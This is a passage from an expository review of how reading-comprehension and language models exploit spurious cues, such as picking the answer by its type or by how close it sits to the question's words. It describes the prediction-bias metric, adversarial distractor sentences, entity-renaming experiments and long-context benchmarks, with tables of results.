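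Accuracy fell sharply in the no-answer version when the share rose to 90%. Across all the tasks, a higher share often hurt performance, but some combinations of model and training method held steady or improved. The largest models may have been more robust, although the researchers call the evidence inconclusive. Every version contained the cue to some degree, so the study measures the effect of adding more of it, not the effect of having any.

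A clearer case of harm comes from questions about what characters in a story believe, such as where one character thinks another thinks the beans are. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on ExploreToM, a dataset that their own audit had flagged for shortcuts, and tested them on ExploreToM and another dataset, Hi-ToM. The table gives the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model.

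| Training on ExploreToM | ExploreToM | Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 43.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 95.8% | 34.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, with written reasoning | 94.3% | 35.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, without written reasoning | 96.1% | 34.0% |

Every method raised the model's scores to near-perfect on the familiar dataset but lowered them on the other. This happened even when the model wrote out its reasoning. The reinforcement learning rewarded correct final answers in the required format equally, whether the model found them by a shortcut or by working through the story.

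A simple rule, based on where the object is when a certain character leaves, solves 95% of Hi-ToM, so it isn't a reliable test of reasoning either. The drop shows that what the models learned from ExploreToM did not transfer, but it doesn't show how well they could reason. When Zhong and colleagues trained with written reasoning on datasets that had passed the audit, performance on other datasets improved, which suggests that the problem was the flagged data, not the training method.

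Training mixtures can also be lopsided by accident. In *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) found that common open instruction-tuning datasets contain few examples whose answers depend on text supplied by the user. Most of the models they tested became worse at finding a sentence in a long text after instruction tuning, but made far fewer errors when the researchers removed the markers that separate the user's words from the model's. Training can therefore make a model less likely to use a skill in the format of a conversation without removing the skill. The mixture can also have the opposite effect. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* reports that models trained on examples with a supplied text rely more on that text and less on memorized knowledge.

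*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) traces a habit of Tülu 3, an open instruction-tuned model, to its training data. The model tends to add "I hope it is correct" when it answers two-part mathematics problems, and the phrase appears in its training examples for such problems. When the researchers removed the phrase from all of those examples, the retrained model never used it. They then separately varied the number of examples with the phrase and the number without it, and both affected how often the model used it. The same design could settle what Lai and colleagues' experiment left open, if researchers varied the number of one-name passages while keeping the number of passages with competing names fixed.

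## Comparing questions the cue can and cannot solve

To measure how much a finished model relies on a cue, researchers can sort the questions in an ordinary test by whether the cue helps answer them, then compare the model's scores on the two groups. This requires no retraining and no new questions. Training copies of a model on different data mixtures shows what produces the shortcut, but not how much a finished model relies on it.

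A difference between the groups may also be due to luck, or to one group being harder for any reader. Mikula and colleagues designed a measure called *prediction bias* that accounts for luck, and compared it with human scores to account for difficulty.

### From a cue to a number

The method has five steps:

1. Write a program that gives each question a value for the cue, such as the number of words between the answer and the nearest word from the question.
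2. Choose a threshold, and split the questions into those at or below it and those above it.
3. Draw 800 questions at random from one group, score the model's answers by exact match, and repeat this 100 times. Do the same with the other group.
4. For each group, cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the results. The rest form an interval.
5. Measure the gap between the two intervals.

If the intervals run from *L*₁ to *U*₁ and from *L*₂ to *U*₂, then

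prediction bias = max(0, *L*₁ − *U*₂, *L*₂ − *U*₁)

Suppose a model scores between 86 and 90 on the questions the cue can solve, and between 80 and 84 on the others. The prediction bias is 86 − 84 = 2 points, although the midpoints, 88 and 82, are 6 points apart. If the first interval ran from 83 to 87 instead, the two would overlap and the bias would be zero, even though the midpoints would still differ by 3.

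Prediction bias is a deliberately cautious measure. Mikula and colleagues put the probability that the true difference is at least as large as the bias at 0.975 × 0.975, or about 95%, so the bias serves as a lower bound, though often a loose one. With samples of 800 questions and scores around 85%, each interval extends about 2.5 points on either side of the average, so the averages must differ by about 5 points before the bias rises above zero. With samples of 5,000, they would have to differ by only about 2 points.

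A model can also lower its prediction bias just by doing worse on the easier group, so Mikula and colleagues report the score on the weaker group as well.

### Counting the names in a passage

Mikula and colleagues suspected that a passage containing several names or places might confuse a model that had reduced question answering to *named entity recognition*, the simpler job of finding names in a text and labelling them by type. Their program identifies the type of entity needed to answer a question, such as a personal name if the question begins with "Who", and counts the entities of that type in the passage. It would count one personal name in the passage about the librarian, the student and Priya, and three in the version with Maria, Tom and Priya.

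A test for answer-type matching should compare passages with one matching name to passages with several. But the researchers chose each threshold by searching for the largest gap, and for this cue the search gave a threshold of zero. The published figures therefore compare passages with no matching entity to passages with at least one, and both versions of the Priya passage fall in the same group.

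This makes the result hard to interpret, especially because Mikula and colleagues report that the weaker group contained 5,006 of the 10,570 questions but don't say which group it was. If models did worse when nothing matched, the reason may be that they had no name to pick, or that the answers were ordinary phrases, whose exact boundaries are harder to identify than those of names. If models did worse when something matched, competing names may have led them to wrong answers. The measured gap would then probably understate the effect of competing names, because the group also contains passages with only one name, where the shortcut helps.

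Shinoda and colleagues split questions by whether there was one candidate of the answer's type or several, which is closer to what a who-question requires. They also left out every question whose answer is not a named entity, so both groups ask for the same kinds of thing. But they had no human scores for comparison.

### The measured biases

The table gives prediction bias in points of exact match on SQuAD's validation questions. The researchers fine-tuned the first five models on SQuAD and prompted T0 and Flan-T5 without further training. They split the questions by nearness at seven words between the answer and the closest question word, and by length at an answer of four words.

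| | Matching names | Nearness to question words | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 2.5 | 8.6 | 12.5 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 3.2 | 6.6 | 11.6 |
| Electra-Base | 2.7 | 8.0 | 10.3 |
| T5-Large | 1.6 | 4.7 | 12.5 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 0.9 | 4.8 | 10.9 |
| T0 | 5.4 | 3.2 | 16.7 |
| Flan-T5-Large | 0.0 | 1.9 | 13.6 |
| Human annotators | 0.7 | 0.3 | 13.6 |

The name cue had a small but measurable effect on most of the models. If BERT-Base had scored 2.5 points higher on the weaker group, which holds just under half the questions, its overall score would have risen by only about 1.2 points.

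BERT-Base may still have matched types often. Under the rule that Weissenborn and colleagues described, a model uses the type to narrow the candidates and nearness to choose among them. Such a model would do as well with three names as with one whenever the right name was closest to the question's words, so its score would depend heavily on distance and very little on the number of names. The fine-tuned models show this pattern. Their bias for nearness is between two and five times their bias for names, and people show almost none. Of the three columns, nearness is the best evidence that the models relied on a spurious cue.

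BERT-Base's gap of 12.5 points for answer length is not clear evidence of a serious bias, because people had a gap of 13.6. Only T0 had a larger gap than people did. Mikula and colleagues suggest that it is harder to decide exactly where a long answer begins and ends, and exact match gives no credit for an answer that is off by a word.

Mikula and colleagues also measured four other cues. For keywords shared by the question and the answer, BERT-Base had a bias of 2.6, against 0.6 for people. Its bias was 1.0 both for the number of words shared by the question and the passage and for the answer's position relative to the question's subject. Every model had a bias of zero for the position of the answer's sentence in the passage, even though this was the shortcut that models learned most readily in Shinoda and colleagues' experiments. A cue that is easy to learn may have little effect if the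 training data contradict it often enough. About two-thirds of SQuAD's training answers lie outside the first sentence, so a model trained on the full dataset sees many counterexamples.

### Two prompted models

T0 and Flan-T5 are at opposite ends of the name column. Flan-T5's value is zero, and it did well on both groups of questions, scoring 86.8 on the weaker one, compared with 78.6 for BERT-Base and 87.5 for RoBERTa-Large. A zero doesn't rule out a gap between the groups, because this measure could miss a difference of nearly 5 points.

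T0's bias of 5.4 can't come from SQuAD, which its developers left out of its training. T0 may have learned the cue from other question-answering datasets. Or it may not have learned SQuAD's conventions for how much of a phrase to include in an answer. It would then lose points mainly on answers that are not names and on long answers, where its gap was also the largest. Flan-T5 was trained on SQuAD, among other tasks, so it could have learned those conventions. The comparison therefore can't show whether prompting, or training on many tasks, makes a model less reliant on names.

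Both prompted models had a smaller bias on the nearness cue than all five fine-tuned models. This fits the idea that fine-tuning on SQuAD alone reinforces the cue, although two prompted models are a small sample.

### Difficulty

Mikula and colleagues used SQuAD's validation set, where three annotators had each marked answers, to estimate how much of each gap is ordinary difficulty. They scored the annotators against one another, measured the prediction bias of each comparison, and reported the smallest. The human figure is therefore a low estimate, so it makes the models look somewhat more biased.

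The difference between the group averages can be estimated from the prediction bias. If the intervals have the width expected for samples of 800, BERT-Base's bias of 2.5 corresponds to a difference of about 8 points, the human bias of 0.7 to about 6, and RoBERTa-Large's 0.9 to about 5. Most of BERT-Base's difference therefore appears in people too, and RoBERTa-Large's is no larger than theirs. The remaining 2 points or so of BERT-Base's difference could come from the cue, from anything else that is harder for a small model than for a person, such as a rare name, or from both.

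A question's difficulty is easily confused with whether a cue can solve it. In an earlier split of SQuAD, Sugawara and colleagues classed a question as easy if BiDAF could partly answer it from two words or if its answer lay in the best-matching sentence, and as hard otherwise. They then checked 30 questions of each kind by hand. Four of the hard questions were ambiguous, compared with one of the easy ones. Among the valid questions, 11 of 23 hard ones required common sense or world knowledge, compared with 5 of 22 easy ones, so the hard questions would have been harder even for a model that used no shortcuts.

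Defining the hard group by a model's own failures can also make the model's score on that group misleadingly low. On MCTest, a set of children's stories with four options per question, the model that Sugawara and colleagues tested scored 34.3% overall but only 4.3% on the hard questions, far below the 25% expected from guessing. It scored about the same whether it was given the whole question or only two words, so it probably gave many of the same answers both times. Removing the questions it had got right from two words therefore removed most of its correct answers, including those that were right by chance. A program that counts names avoids this problem because it sorts the questions without using the model's answers.

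### The choice of threshold

The thresholds do depend on a model, because Mikula and colleagues tuned them on BERT-Base. They used the same validation questions for the tuning and for the results. Tuning picks the threshold with the largest gap, and the largest of several noisy gaps is likely to be a little too large, so BERT-Base's figures may be slightly inflated. The effect is probably small for a cue that takes only whole numbers, like the count of names, because there are few thresholds to choose from.

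A threshold tuned for BERT-Base may miss the point at which another model starts to perform worse. Flan-T5-Large might perform differently on passages with one name and passages with several, but a split at zero would not reveal the difference.

Small differences between models also mean little. Each end of an interval is determined by the two or three most extreme of a group's 100 results, and Mikula and colleagues trained each model only once. The gap between RoBERTa-Large's 0.9 and the human 0.7 could easily be due to chance.

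### The same split in 2025

Štefánik and colleagues repeated the measurement on ten models, all trained on SQuAD. Five were among the most downloaded question-answering models on Hugging Face, and the researchers trained the other five themselves. They report the percentage of its accuracy that a model loses when the cue doesn't apply. Multiplying that percentage by the model's overall score gives a rough estimate of the loss in percentage points.

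| | Name bias, 2024 (points) | Relative drop, 2025 | Same drop in points (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 2.5 | 3.70% | 3.0 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 3.2 | 2.64% | 2.2 |
| Electra-Base | 2.7 | 2.44% | 2.1 |
| T5-Large | 1.6 | 1.81% | 1.6 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 0.9 | 1.27% | 1.1 |

The larger models again show less bias than the smaller ones, but RoBERTa-Base now shows less than BERT-Base, the reverse of the earlier result. Mikula and colleagues had speculated, partly because of that earlier result, that pretraining on more text might make a model more likely to rely on finding names. The newer figures don't support that idea. The details of fine-tuning also seem to matter, because a popular downloadable version of RoBERTa-Base had a drop of only 1.07%, less than half that of the version the researchers trained.

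In all ten models, the drop was larger for nearness (4.13% to 11.57%) than for names (1.07% to 3.70%). Without human scores for comparison, we can't tell how much of each drop occurred because the questions were harder regardless of the cue.

Štefánik and colleagues describe the name cue as the assumption that the answer contains the first entity of the type the question asks for, whereas the 2024 definition counts all such entities. Both studies used the same software, so they probably measured the same thing, but the two descriptions would sort some passages differently. In "Maria lent a book to Tom, who gave it to Priya", the first matching entity, Maria, is the wrong answer to "Who ended up with the book?", while the count shows only that there are three such entities.

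### Models from 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have published this split for a general model from 2025 or 2026. The most recent direct measurements of the name cue cover T0 and Flan-T5 among prompted models, and the ten SQuAD-trained models among fine-tuned ones.

Most recent studies of other cues have used different methods. *UNMASK* (2026) searches for cues statistically, then tests whether they affect a model's predictions. On the sentence-comparison dataset MNLI, it found ten cues linked to particular answers. BERT and RoBERTa both relied on six of them, and BERT alone relied on three more. The strongest effects, of 11 to 15 percentage points, came from words that the two sentences shared. However, both models are old, and the task doesn't involve choosing a name from a text.

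*Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features* (2025) covers larger systems, including GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. It tested whether the models' accuracy changed when the texts they had to answer from were altered. The closed models were very robust overall but still sensitive to some of the changes. The results do not address competing names.

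The logic test by Chen and colleagues comes closest to comparing questions a cue can and cannot solve on a current model. GPT-5.5's score dropped much less than Llama3-70B's on the items that a simple rule gets wrong. But that rule did not involve names, which a model could treat differently.

The 2024 procedure would need some changes before being run on current models. It should separate questions whose passage contains one matching name from those whose passage contains several, and use only questions whose answers are names. A second language model should grade the answers instead of exact match. The passages should be new so that a model cannot answer from memory.

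Prediction bias is also less informative when scores are high. Suppose a model gets 99% of the one-name passages right and 97% of the passages with several names. Its error rate is three times as high on the passages with several names, yet with samples of 800 questions its prediction bias would be only about 0.1. Researchers testing such a strong model would need larger samples and would do better to compare error rates.

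## Changing names and adding competing names to the passage

When researchers sort an existing test's questions by whether a cue can solve them, the ones it can't solve may be harder for other reasons. Editing the passage avoids much of this problem because researchers can compare a model's answers to the same question before and after the edit. Suppose a model correctly answers "Who ended up with the book?" but gets it wrong after a researcher adds a sentence about someone else. The question, the right answer and the rest of the passage are unchanged, so the new sentence probably caused the error.

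The shortcut such a test can reveal depends on the edit. Some edits make answer-type matching fail, while others leave it fully effective and expose a different shortcut.

### The wrong quarterback

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added a misleading sentence to the end of SQuAD passages. One passage describes how Peyton Manning became the oldest quarterback to play in a Super Bowl, breaking the record of John Elway, who won Super Bowl XXXIII at 38. When asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, a combination of several BiDAF networks answered "John Elway". After the researchers added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", the answer changed to "Jeff Dean".

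They made these sentences in four steps:

1. Change what the question asks about. Software replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites, and names and numbers with similar ones. A question about which ABC division handles domestic television distribution becomes one about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. Pick a fake answer of the same type as the real one. The researchers sorted answers into 26 types and chose one fake answer for each, such as "Jeff Dean" for people.
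3. Combine the two into a statement, using about 50 hand-written rules. The television question produces "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Pay crowdworkers to correct the grammar. Five people edit each sentence, and three others throw out any version that is still ungrammatical or that conflicts with the right answer.

The finished sentence contains a phrase of the right type close to many of the question's words, so it meets both conditions of the rule Weissenborn and colleagues described. To reject it, a model has to distinguish the Champ Bowl from the Super Bowl.

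In the main test, AddSent, the researchers tried up to five versions of the added sentence on each model and kept the one that produced the worst answer. In a milder test, AddOneSent, they added one version at random. They ran both tests on 1,000 SQuAD questions. The average F1 of sixteen published models fell from 75.4 to 36.4 on AddSent and to about 47 on AddOneSent. Every model lost at least 20 points on AddOneSent.

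The errors were the kind expected from models that use the shortcut. Jia and Liang looked at questions that four of the models had answered correctly before the change and wrongly after it. In 96.6% of these cases, the wrong answer came from the added sentence.

Adding a competing answer of the right type did not always mislead the models, though. The added sentence misled them less often when the question was short. Changing one word of a short question removes much of its resemblance to the added sentence, whereas a long question still shares many words with it. Questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of the BiDAF combination's successes but only 11.8% of its failures. The models therefore seem to have relied on shared words at least as much as on type.

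Some of the fragility had nothing to do with names. In the AddCommon test, a program searched for strings of ten common English words that would mislead a particular model. The strings made no sense, and the program did not draw on the question's words. Even so, adding them lowered the average F1 of four models from 75.7 to 46.1. When the program could also use words from the question, the average fell to 6.7. These strings exploit the weaknesses of individual models, and the ones made with question words did much less damage to other models. AddOneSent is better evidence of a shared shortcut, because the researchers wrote its sentences without consulting any model.

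### People on the same passages

One objection is that the edited passages are unnatural or ambiguous. An article about television would not mention an NBC division of Central Park, and a reader might wonder whether the sentence is a trick. Jia and Liang therefore gave the same passages to crowdworkers and took the majority answer of three people. The table gives F1 scores.

| Passage | People | Average of sixteen models |
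|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.6 | 75.4 |
| One added sentence, chosen at random | 89.2 | about 47 |
| The most harmful of up to five sentences | 79.5 | 36.4 |

Adding a random sentence lowered people's scores by 3.4 points and the models' scores by nearly 29. People's larger drop in the last row comes mostly from the method, which counts only the worst answer across up to five versions of a question. Anyone who answers that many versions is likely to get one wrong. Only 27.3% of the new human errors came from the added sentence.

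Ambiguity can't account for much of the models' drop either. Jia and Liang checked 100 of the BiDAF combination's failures by hand and found only one in which the added sentence arguably answered the question.

The objection that the added sentences are unnatural is harder to dismiss. People can tell that a remark about Jeff Dean doesn't belong in the passage and so ignore it without comparing the two bowls. Training on ordinary Wikipedia paragraphs doesn't require a model to learn this. The test shows that the models lacked an ability people have, but it probably exaggerates how often they would fail on natural passages, where a competing name is relevant to the passage and its sentence seldom resembles the question so closely.

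Training on such passages helped less than it first appeared to. Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF on data that included uncorrected versions of the misleading sentences, and its AddSent score rose from 34.8 to 70.4. They then moved the misleading sentence to the start of the passage and used new fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" in place of "Jeff Dean". The retrained model scored 39.2, barely better than the original model's 34.3. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and a short list of names. A program that always edits passages in the same way gives the model a new cue, which is one reason to have people write the difficult questions, as Bartolo and colleagues did for the dataset AdversarialQA.

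### Questions without an answer

Test designers can also leave the passage alone and change the question. SQuAD 2.0 (2018) includes unanswerable questions for which the passage contains a plausible wrong answer but no right one. For example, the sentence "Maria lent a book to Tom, who gave it to Priya" does not answer "Who lent the book to Maria?", but it names three people and contains most of the question's words.

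This edit defeats any shortcut that always returns an answer. Matching the answer type will be wrong every time, and looking for words shared by the question and the passage also favors a wrong answer. Unlike an added sentence, the edit doesn't put anything strange into the passage.

A model can still get unanswerable questions right without reading the passage if it learns which questions tend to have no answer. Sen and Saffari found that "n't" appeared mostly in unanswerable questions, so a model could easily learn to use it as a cue. A model that refuses every question would also get all the unanswerable ones right, so a score on them means little without the score on answerable questions from the same passages.

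Two of the current models in Wang and Song's study always declined to answer when a text didn't give someone's occupation. But a text about joining a choir contains no other occupation that a model could wrongly choose, so that result doesn't show how the models would respond if the text included one.

### Small edits that change the answer

*Contrast sets*, which researchers introduced in 2020, are groups of nearly identical items with different right answers. For example, replacing "gave" with "showed" in "Maria lent a book to Tom, who gave it to Priya" changes the answer to "Who ended up with the book?" from Priya to Tom.

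Both sentences contain the same names in the same places, at the same distance from the same words. Any rule based on type, position or nearness gives the same answer to both and can get at most one of them right. A model that picks one of the three names at random gets both right only one time in nine:

1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9

So the pair is most informative when a model gets credit only for answering both correctly. Srikanth and Rudinger's rewritten items follow the same principle.

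Contrast sets avoid the oddness of Jia and Liang's sentences, because both versions can be ordinary English. They take more work to make, since someone has to write and check each edit. An edit can also make an item harder. "Gave it to Priya" states where the book went, but with "showed it to Priya" the reader has to infer that Tom kept it. A model that fails only on the second version might be weak at that inference rather than using a shortcut, so people need to answer both versions too.

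### Renaming the answer

Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming*, changed only names. Their software finds the name of a person, organisation or place in the right answer and replaces it throughout the passage, question and answer. The new name comes from other answers in the same test or from a database of real names, or is a random string of letters such as "Uqlcs".

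The table shows exact match for BERT, fine-tuned on each dataset. The last column covers only answers that are people.

| Dataset | Original names | Database names | Random letters | Drop for people, database names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 81.2 | 78.8 | 76.9 | 1.1 |
| Natural Questions | 64.4 | 62.1 | 59.0 | 1.3 |
| HotpotQA | 60.0 | 54.9 | 49.5 | 2.3 |
| SearchQA | 69.5 | 50.2 | 23.6 | 15.1 |
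| TriviaQA | 73.4 | 50.4 | 25.4 | 19.0 |

The small drop on SQuAD is not evidence against answer-type matching. A model that answers a who-question with the only person in the passage will be just as accurate after "Priya" becomes "Ashvith". The answer is still a person after renaming, so the change tests only whether the model relies on what it knows about a particular name.

The random letters are a slightly different test, because "Uqlcs" doesn't look like a person's name. BERT still scored 76.9 on SQuAD, so it must have found most of these answers from the surrounding words. This doesn't rule out type matching either, since those words can also reveal the answer's type.

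The large drops on SearchQA and TriviaQA probably occur because the datasets' creators paired questions with web texts that contain the answer, whether or not the texts give enough evidence for it. Yan and colleagues suggest that a model trained on such pairs can't learn to read from them consistently, so it learns facts about names instead. For example, it might pick Jack Higgins for any question about a British author.

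The same explanation suggests that some renamed questions may be unfair. If the text never says that Jack Higgins is an author, someone who knows of him can still answer, but no one can once he is renamed "Ashvith". Yan and colleagues report no human scores on the renamed items, so some of the drop may come from questions that renaming made impossible to answer.

Software errors are a less likely explanation. In a check of 30 TriviaQA items for each kind of name, the software replaced 86.7% of people's names and 96.7% of place names correctly. Yet BERT lost 36.3 points on renamed places, nearly twice as much as on renamed people.

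### Television characters under new names

Large language models were trained on far more text than BERT, including many scripts. *Beyond Math* (Jiang and Ferraro, 2026) tested whether this lets them answer questions about characters from memory. The study used GPT-4o, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek V3, all released in 2024, on six existing datasets.

In one task, the models saw a scene from a series such as *Friends* or *The Big Bang Theory* with codes in place of the speakers' names, and had to identify each speaker. The researchers then replaced the main characters' names with Chinese ones, so Sheldon and Amy, for instance, might become Jie Zhang and Xiaoling Wang.

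| Task | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3-70B | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the speaker, original names | 78.2% | 61.4% | 60.8% |
| Identify the speaker, new names | 32.0% | 31.9% | 29.7% |
| Answer a question from *Friends* dialogue, original names | 44.3% | 45.7% | 42.8% |
| Answer a question from *Friends* dialogue, new names | 38.6% | 42.9% | 39.4% |
| Name the work a passage comes from, original names | 98% | 94% | 96% |
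| Name the work a passage comes from, new names | 40% | 24% | 32% |

The last two rows come from a separate set of 200 passages from series, films and novels. They support the explanation that the new names prevented the models from using memorised information, because recognising the work depends mainly on memory.

A second piece of evidence is weaker. Jiang and Ferraro told the models to recall the speaker directly from memory, and GPT-4o scored about 77%, almost the same as without that instruction. When they told it to use relationships, events and personality instead, it scored about 70%. They take these results as a sign that the models were already relying on memory without being told to, but a model could get a similar score using a different method.

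To test whether the new names made the scenes harder, the researchers gave three people 100 multiple-choice items, first with the original names and then with new ones. The scores of the two who had never watched the series changed from 46.2% to 47.1% and from 60.7% to 58.0%. The third, who knew the series, scored 86.6% and then 84.4%. None of them found an item that the new names had made unsolvable.

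This is reassuring, but the sample was only three people, and they always saw the original version first, so they may have remembered some of their answers. One published list of replacement names also swaps the characters' genders, giving Joey a woman's name, which could mislead a reader who pays attention to "he" and "she".

The third person's results also show that using memory isn't necessarily cheating. Knowing the characters gives someone a large advantage in guessing who is speaking, and the third person kept that advantage when the names changed. The models' knowledge was much more closely tied to the original names.

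The drop of up to 46 points has little relevance to ordinary who-questions. In the *Friends* question-answering task, where the answer is a span of the dialogue, renaming lowered the models' scores by only 2.8 to 5.7 points. As with SQuAD, the names mattered much less when the text contained the answer. Remembering a script is also a different shortcut from answer-type matching, which would work equally well with either set of names.

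### One character in a long text

In real use, a passage may be as long as a book. Researchers test models on long passages by hiding a relevant sentence, the "needle", in a long irrelevant text, the "haystack", and asking about it. The question often repeats words from the needle, so a model can find the needle by looking for those words. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removes this cue by using needles and questions with very little wording in common.

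In one needle, Stuart has been vegan for years, and the question is "Which character cannot eat Brandade?" Answering it requires connecting his being vegan with the fact that brandade contains fish. The question asks for a character, so answer-type matching narrows the candidates to people, but it doesn't identify which of the people named in the text is correct. Choosing the name nearest to the question's distinctive words doesn't help either, because the needle contains none of them.

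GPT-4o scored 99.3% on short texts but 69.7% on texts of 32,000 *tokens*, the words and word fragments that a model processes. Small models do far worse. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) gives scores for two open models on NoLiMa and on a question-answering task from RULER, another long-text benchmark. The RULER task hides the passage containing the answer among other passages.

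| Length in tokens | Qwen2.5-7B, NoLiMa | Qwen2.5-7B, RULER | Qwen3-4B, NoLiMa | Qwen3-4B, RULER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 36.7% | 86.4% | 30.6% | 85.2% |
| 8,000 | 32.9% | 82.4% | 19.4% | 80.0% |
| 16,000 | 27.2% | 80.8% | 10.3% | 77.0% |
| 32,000 | 17.2% | 77.0% | 4.0% | 75.4% |

As the text grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B lost about a tenth of its score on RULER and more than half on NoLiMa. Length alone can't explain the difference, because the lengths were the same on both tests. A likely reason is that NoLiMa lacks word overlap between the question and the needle, and a more direct comparison by Modarressi and colleagues supports this. When the question repeated the needle's words, models could still find the needle in long texts. Adding a sentence that repeated a key word from the question but didn't answer it lowered their scores.

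Missing outside knowledge could explain some of the low scores, since a small model may not know what brandade is, but it can't explain all of them. The 2026 paper's method raised Qwen2.5-7B's score at 4,000 tokens from 36.7% to 56.5% by adjusting how the model represents the positions of words. This doesn't teach the model about food, so in many cases it must already have had the knowledge and failed to connect it to the right sentence.

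According to *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), accuracy falls as a text grows, even when a model can retrieve all the relevant evidence. A researcher who adds ten paragraphs about other people and sees the score drop therefore can't attribute the whole drop to the extra names.

A correct name may also be a lucky guess. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, made NoLiMa stricter by requiring the model to cite the lines that support its answer. If the sentence about Stuart is on line 1,284, the answer "Stuart" earns full credit only with that line number. They tested models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on texts of up to a million characters. They also built a separate test in which each answer requires two facts. On that test, every leading model they evaluated gave the right answer and cited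 the right lines at least 98% of the time when the text was 10,000 characters long.

Checking a model's citations is a good way to detect answers that came from memory rather than the text, but a less good way to detect a lucky choice of name. When a text contradicted common knowledge, Banerjee and colleagues found a growing gap between how often models answered correctly and how often they could also point to the evidence. But if Stuart appears in only one line of the text, a model that picked him at random could find that line afterwards and cite it.

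### Text that should make no difference

Any edit might change a model's answer, even one that adds no names or relevant words. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, measured this by placing 10,000 tokens of made-up words before ordinary test questions. They tested eight models on up to 500 questions from each of four datasets, comparing 20 attempts at each question without the extra text to 20 with it.

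Let Δᵢ be the change in a model's accuracy on question *i*. The usual measure is the average of these changes, but gains and losses can cancel out. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report *instability*, the average size of the change whatever its direction:

instability = (1/*N*) Σ |Δᵢ|

Their third measure, *worst-tail degradation*, is the average drop in accuracy on the 10% of questions where accuracy fell most. If accuracy rises by 50 points on one question out of ten, falls by 50 on another and stays the same on the rest, the average change is zero, but instability is 10 points and worst-tail degradation is 50.

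The results below are in percentage points and are for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. The researchers subtracted the instability and degradation they would expect from chance variation between attempts.

| Model | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
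| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by less than a point on all four datasets, but some of its answers still changed. Different models were unstable on different questions, with no correlation between them on average, so faulty questions are unlikely to be the main cause of the instability. Adding just ten tokens of nonsense also had an effect.

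These figures come from models with reasoning turned off. When Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to work through each MMLU-Pro question step by step, its instability fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points and its worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4. More reasoning did not always help further, and it never eliminated the problem.

This study doesn't measure answer-type matching, because its questions had no passage and its made-up words contained no rival names. It does show that a test with rival names has to rule out changes that any added text would cause. If a researcher adds a sentence about Helen and counts only the answers that go from right to wrong, the count will include some of those changes. A fall in average accuracy is more informative because random changes in both directions tend to cancel. If the wrong answers are mostly "Helen", the new name is a much better explanation than general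 instability.

### Separating names from length and memory

Small changes to one passage can help separate these causes. For example, the passage might be "A librarian lent a book to a student, who gave it to Priya," and the question "Who ended up with the book?" The table shows how often three simple strategies would give the right answer: picking any person's name at random, picking the name closest to the question's main words, and always answering "Priya" after memorising the original passage.

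| Change to the passage | Any name | Name closest to the question's words | Memorised answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Add "It rained all afternoon." | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Add "Helen watered the garden." | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Add "Helen ended up with the umbrella." | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Change "Priya" to "Velda" | 100% | 100% | 0% |

A model that reads the passage should answer every version correctly. If any extra text disturbs a model, it would do worse with the sentence about rain, so the score on that version is a better baseline for the two sentences about Helen than the score on the original. In a test of longer texts, the added parts would also need to match in length.

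The existing studies each cover part of this table. Jia and Liang added sentences like the one about the umbrella, but did not compare them with an ordinary sentence that had no rival answer. Yan and colleagues changed names without adding rival answers, as did Jiang and Ferraro. Zhang and colleagues tested newer models, but only for the effect of irrelevant text. If accuracy fell only with the umbrella sentence, that would suggest word matching. If it fell with both sentences about Helen, and the usual wrong answer was "Helen", that would be much stronger evidence that the model was just picking out a name.

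## Testing on datasets from other sources

Jia and Liang's sentence about the Champ Bowl is unlike anything in a real article. To test models on unaltered text, researchers usually train them on one dataset and score them on another. The difference between the two datasets is a *natural distribution shift*, meaning that it comes from the sources of the text and questions rather than from edits meant to mislead. If a model trained on SQuAD also does well on questions about news stories, this suggests that it has learned more than SQuAD's quirks, provided that the cues that work in SQuAD fail in the news stories.

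### SQuAD questions about news, posts and reviews

Two datasets usually differ in several ways at once. *MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (Fisch, Talmor and colleagues, 2019) explains, for example, that the crowdworkers who wrote NewsQA's questions saw only the headline and summary of a CNN story, whereas SQuAD's saw the whole paragraph. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) changed only the source of the text, following SQuAD's original procedure almost exactly. They collected nearly 38,000 new questions on Wikipedia articles, *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products, and tested more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard on these questions. For comparison, the researchers answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves, after practising on 500.

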